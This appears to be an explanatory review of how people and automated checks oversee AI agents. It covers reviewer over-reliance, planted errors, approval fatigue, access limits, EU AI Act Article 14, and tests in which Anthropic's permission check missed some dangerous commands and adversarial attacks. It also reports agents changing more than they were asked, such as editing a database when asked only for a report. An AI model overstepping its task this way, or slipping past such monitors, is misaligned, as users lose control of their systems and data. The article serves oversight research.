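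Either rate is easy to improve alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has an over-reliance rate of zero, but the agent gets nothing done. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of people's skill with AI measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer looks for signs of trouble among many harmless events. Overseers can always miss fewer problems by raising the alarm more often, but to improve both rates they need better information or more skill.

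*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action approved 55% of the bad requests and refused 8% of the good ones. Another group saw a screen that repeated the user's original restriction and explained how the action related to earlier steps. They approved only 24% of the bad requests but refused 14% of the good ones.

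Whether that is an improvement depends on how common and how harmful bad requests are. If the same rates held for the 1,000 actions above, the better screen would stop about six more dangerous actions and block about 57 more safe ones, or roughly nine safe actions for each dangerous one. That trade would be well worth making if a dangerous action could wipe out a customer database, but not if it would only waste a minute. The rates probably would not hold, because people who see a bad request only once in 50 prompts would likely pay less attention.

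Researchers define the rates in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. About half used a narrower definition that counts only cases where a person decided first and then received conflicting advice. This separates people the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. People who review an agent's actions rarely have a first answer of their own, so the simpler definition, which doesn't require one, is more practical for them.

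An overall rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people resolved the hidden fault 75% of the time in one task and 8% of the time in another. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. They dropped a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

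Another reason to report the rates separately is that one error can do more harm than the other. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers who ask a chatbot for advice. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training and colleagues, but one who accepts a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. Over-reliance is usually the worse error here. But if the chatbot correctly warns that a child needs hospital treatment and nobody else has noticed, rejecting its advice could be just as harmful.

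### Audits and planted errors

Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and the reviewer's decisions alone cannot show that. One solution is an audit, in which someone rechecks a sample of decisions more carefully.

Refusals are quick to audit because there are so few of them. In the example, checking all 30 would show that the first reviewer was right to refuse 20 actions and the second was right to refuse only three. But auditing refusals does not measure over-reliance. A reviewer whose only refusal was correct would have a perfect record on refusals, even if they had approved 19 dangerous actions.

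Approvals take more work to check. An auditor who checked 100 of the second reviewer's 970 approvals at random would have about a 15% chance of finding none of the 17 dangerous ones. It would be more efficient to check every approval that involved live data, passwords or deletion, plus one in ten of the rest, and to count each dangerous action found in that sample as ten.

An auditor also needs a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Auditors miss things too, and one who recognises half of the dangerous approvals will undercount them by about half.

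Planted errors avoid this last problem, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. An organisation could occasionally show reviewers a request they should refuse, and make sure that approving it has no effect, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. To measure under-reliance, it would also have to plant requests that look odd but are safe.

One reviewer will rarely see enough planted errors for a precise estimate. If someone approves 17 of 20, their true approval rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. If a team approves 85 of 100, the range narrows to between 76% and 91%. An organisation would therefore usually have to combine results from many people doing similar work.

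Planting errors also changes the conditions it is meant to measure. Adding 20 dangerous requests to the 1,000 would nearly double the dangerous share, from 2% to 4%, and reviewers who know about the tests may become more alert. That might be good for safety, but it would raise the measured catch rate above the rate in ordinary work. Obvious errors would also inflate the measured rate, so it would be best to model planted errors on real failures and compare the results with an audit.

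### Asking less often and explaining more

The most direct way to reduce careless approval is to ask for fewer approvals. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely heavily on users' approval, which creates a high risk of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

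Careful review also takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 33 seconds with the better screen and 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 decisions would take more than nine hours, while 50 would take less than half an hour.

The difficulty is choosing the right 50. Suppose they include 15 of the 20 dangerous actions, and the reviewer approves 24% of those 15. Then about four dangerous actions get through review and five more never reach it. The total of nine is about half as many as the second reviewer approved, but more than half of them go ahead unreviewed.

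Reviewers also can't spot some dangers by looking at a single action. Sending a report to a company's auditor looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the report from data the user wanted to keep private. Most of the improvement in Hossain and colleagues' experiment came from giving people such context. Showing them a chronological log of the agent's work, the user's restriction and the exact details of the action cut approvals of bad requests from 55% to 33%. Organising the same facts around the action's consequences lowered the figure to 24%, but with only 20 people per group, the further drop could be due to chance.

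According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial use show only a raw command on a single line. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action. A user could then spend ten seconds reviewing a change to a backed-up file and ten minutes reviewing one that would permanently delete customer records.

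### Plans and irreversible actions

Reviewing a plan lets someone decide on many steps at once, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. But a plan shows only the intended steps. An agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task, and 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked it to. Approving a plan is much more useful if the agent has to pause before departing from it.

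Irreversible actions deserve a separate decision even if they were in the plan. Anthropic promotes its automated check as safer than typical human review but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Backups reduce the number of such decisions. If a developer can restore a deleted file in a minute, a mistaken approval does little harm, and the developer can focus on something else. But a backup can't recall an email or make a leaked document private again.

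### Practice with failures

The process-plant experiments showed that people who practise with failures become more careful, but mainly about the kind they practised with. The effect may also be brief. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some tasks contained an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail. When a task with a hidden fault came immediately afterwards, people resolved it in 12 of 24 cases, compared with only one of 11 when they completed one task with correct code in between.

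Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But a single success might well make a user relax, and a reliable agent succeeds many times in a row.

Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks. Even so, an organisation that plants errors could easily tell reviewers afterwards what they missed, so that the tests also serve as practice.

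### Automated checks

Boredom does not affect an automated check. Anthropic ran Claude Code's check on the 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers had seen. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well early and late in a session. At that rate, it would let through about two of the 20 dangerous actions among the 1,000 above.

The check might do worse on real commands, which may not be as clearly dangerous as the planted ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks designed to make it fail. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which automated permission systems missed some cases where agents overstepped ambiguous instructions.

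Adding human review to an automated check may help less than expected. Of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's check allowed, the testers refused only six. Adding their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who knew their own project might have added more, especially if they had reviewed only the few cases the check rated as uncertain.

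Anthropic's announcement gives no under-reliance rate for the check, so readers cannot tell how many safe actions it blocks. One customer reported that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic does not say in the announcement how many of those blocks were justified.

Hossain and colleagues measured both how well a check of their own prevented harm and how it affected ordinary tasks. The check traced where the agent's files came from and compared each action with the user's restrictions. They tested it with two small language models. In 240 runs that included an attack, the check cut the number with a harmful result from 110 to 13. In 240 ordinary runs, the number of completed tasks fell from 214 to 206. When the check had only partial records of what the agent had done, only 77% of ordinary tasks were completed, because it blocked any action it could not assess.

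### Limits on access

Access limits protect a system even when the reviewer isn't paying attention. Suppose 15 of the 20 dangerous actions need a password the agent does not have. The second reviewer, who approves 85% of dangerous actions, would then let through about four instead of 17 without becoming any more careful.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns, however, that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the limits are set up correctly. The limits also cannot protect anything the agent needs for its work. An agent that answers billing questions must be able to read customers' bills, so its owner may have to combine narrow access with an automated check on what it sends out.

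Willison pointed out that Anthropic's check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The access limits he prefers work even against failures nobody has thought to test for.

### When the model changes

Test results apply to the version of an agent that was tested. The outside firm that tried prompt injection on Claude Code also tested OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its automated reviewer, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results.

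Switching to a new model can change both the agent's error rate and how often people notice its errors, so an organisation would need to retest the agent and its reviewers. It could keep a set of tasks on which earlier models failed, and add new tasks in case the new model fails differently. Even perfect results would not rule out rare failures. Until the tests are done, the old model's record is weak grounds for either expanding or further restricting the new model's access.

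### Learning from heavy users' distrust

Heavy users have seen more failures than other users, so their distrust is worth investigating. A specific failure is much more useful than "I don't trust it" to whoever sets an agent's permissions. For example, a user might describe how a particular version changed a database when asked only for a report. A good failure report would record the task, the version, what the agent did, the harm and how the user noticed. Others could then try to reproduce the failure and turn it into a test or a planted error.

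Wu and colleagues found that developers tend to want checks where they have seen agents go wrong. Of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it was using more of either than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. Of those who had stopped an agent because it changed more than they had asked, 59% wanted it to check in before departing from its plan, compared with 34% of the rest.

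But risky commands showed no such pattern, so users' requests may not be a good guide to rare and serious dangers. Reports also leave out errors that nobody noticed. And the number of reports means little without the number of sessions. A team that reports 20 failures in 10,000 sessions has a lower rate (0.2%) than one that reports five in 500 (1%), despite reporting four times as many failures.

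An agent's permissions should not depend only on how much its users trust it. A suspicious user may be remembering a model that has since been replaced, or may distrust the agent's designs but approve its commands without reading them. A confident user may have missed most of the agent's errors. Users' reports can help decide what to test, but permissions should also depend on the test results and on how much damage the agent could do.

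### When restrictions backfire

Critics of tight restrictions worry about losing useful work. If a new agent can safely do a task that takes a person a week, a rule written for its predecessor could waste that week every time. The under-reliance rate includes part of this loss, the safe actions that reviewers refuse, but leaves out tasks that nobody gives the agent because of the rules.

Strict rules can also lead users to turn safeguards off. Suppose one safeguard stops 90% of dangerous actions but is so irritating that half of users disable it, while another stops 70% and only 5% disable it. If all users face the same dangers, the strict safeguard stops 45% of dangerous actions overall and the milder one stops 66.5%. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

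An employer can lock the settings, but that does not make people read the prompts. Locking them also makes mistakes in the rules more harmful, because users can't work around a bad rule. Tracking how often people disable a safeguard or ask for exceptions would help the employer tell whether it is too strict, too annoying or simply unpopular.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The people in charge must be able to:

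- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

High-risk systems include the safety components of certain products, as well as systems used for some sensitive purposes in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An agent that writes ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk.

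These rules do not apply yet. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

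Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law puts the duty to make people aware of automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should have it. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, but the organisation using the system controls workload, motivation and other conditions that also affect the bias. That organisation must assign competent people to oversee the system, but it has no duty to make them aware of automation bias.

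Awareness of incidents may not be enough, since it did not seem to make Wu and colleagues' respondents more careful. More specific information may work better. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues introduced the system in different ways, and only explaining one of its limitations reliably affected how well people's trust in individual assessments matched the system's performance. The match did not steadily improve as people worked through the 15 cases.

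Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Planted errors could partly solve this problem, since the right decision is known in advance. Article 14 does not require such tests or set a maximum over-reliance rate. Forthcoming technical standards could do so, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the latest research on automation bias.
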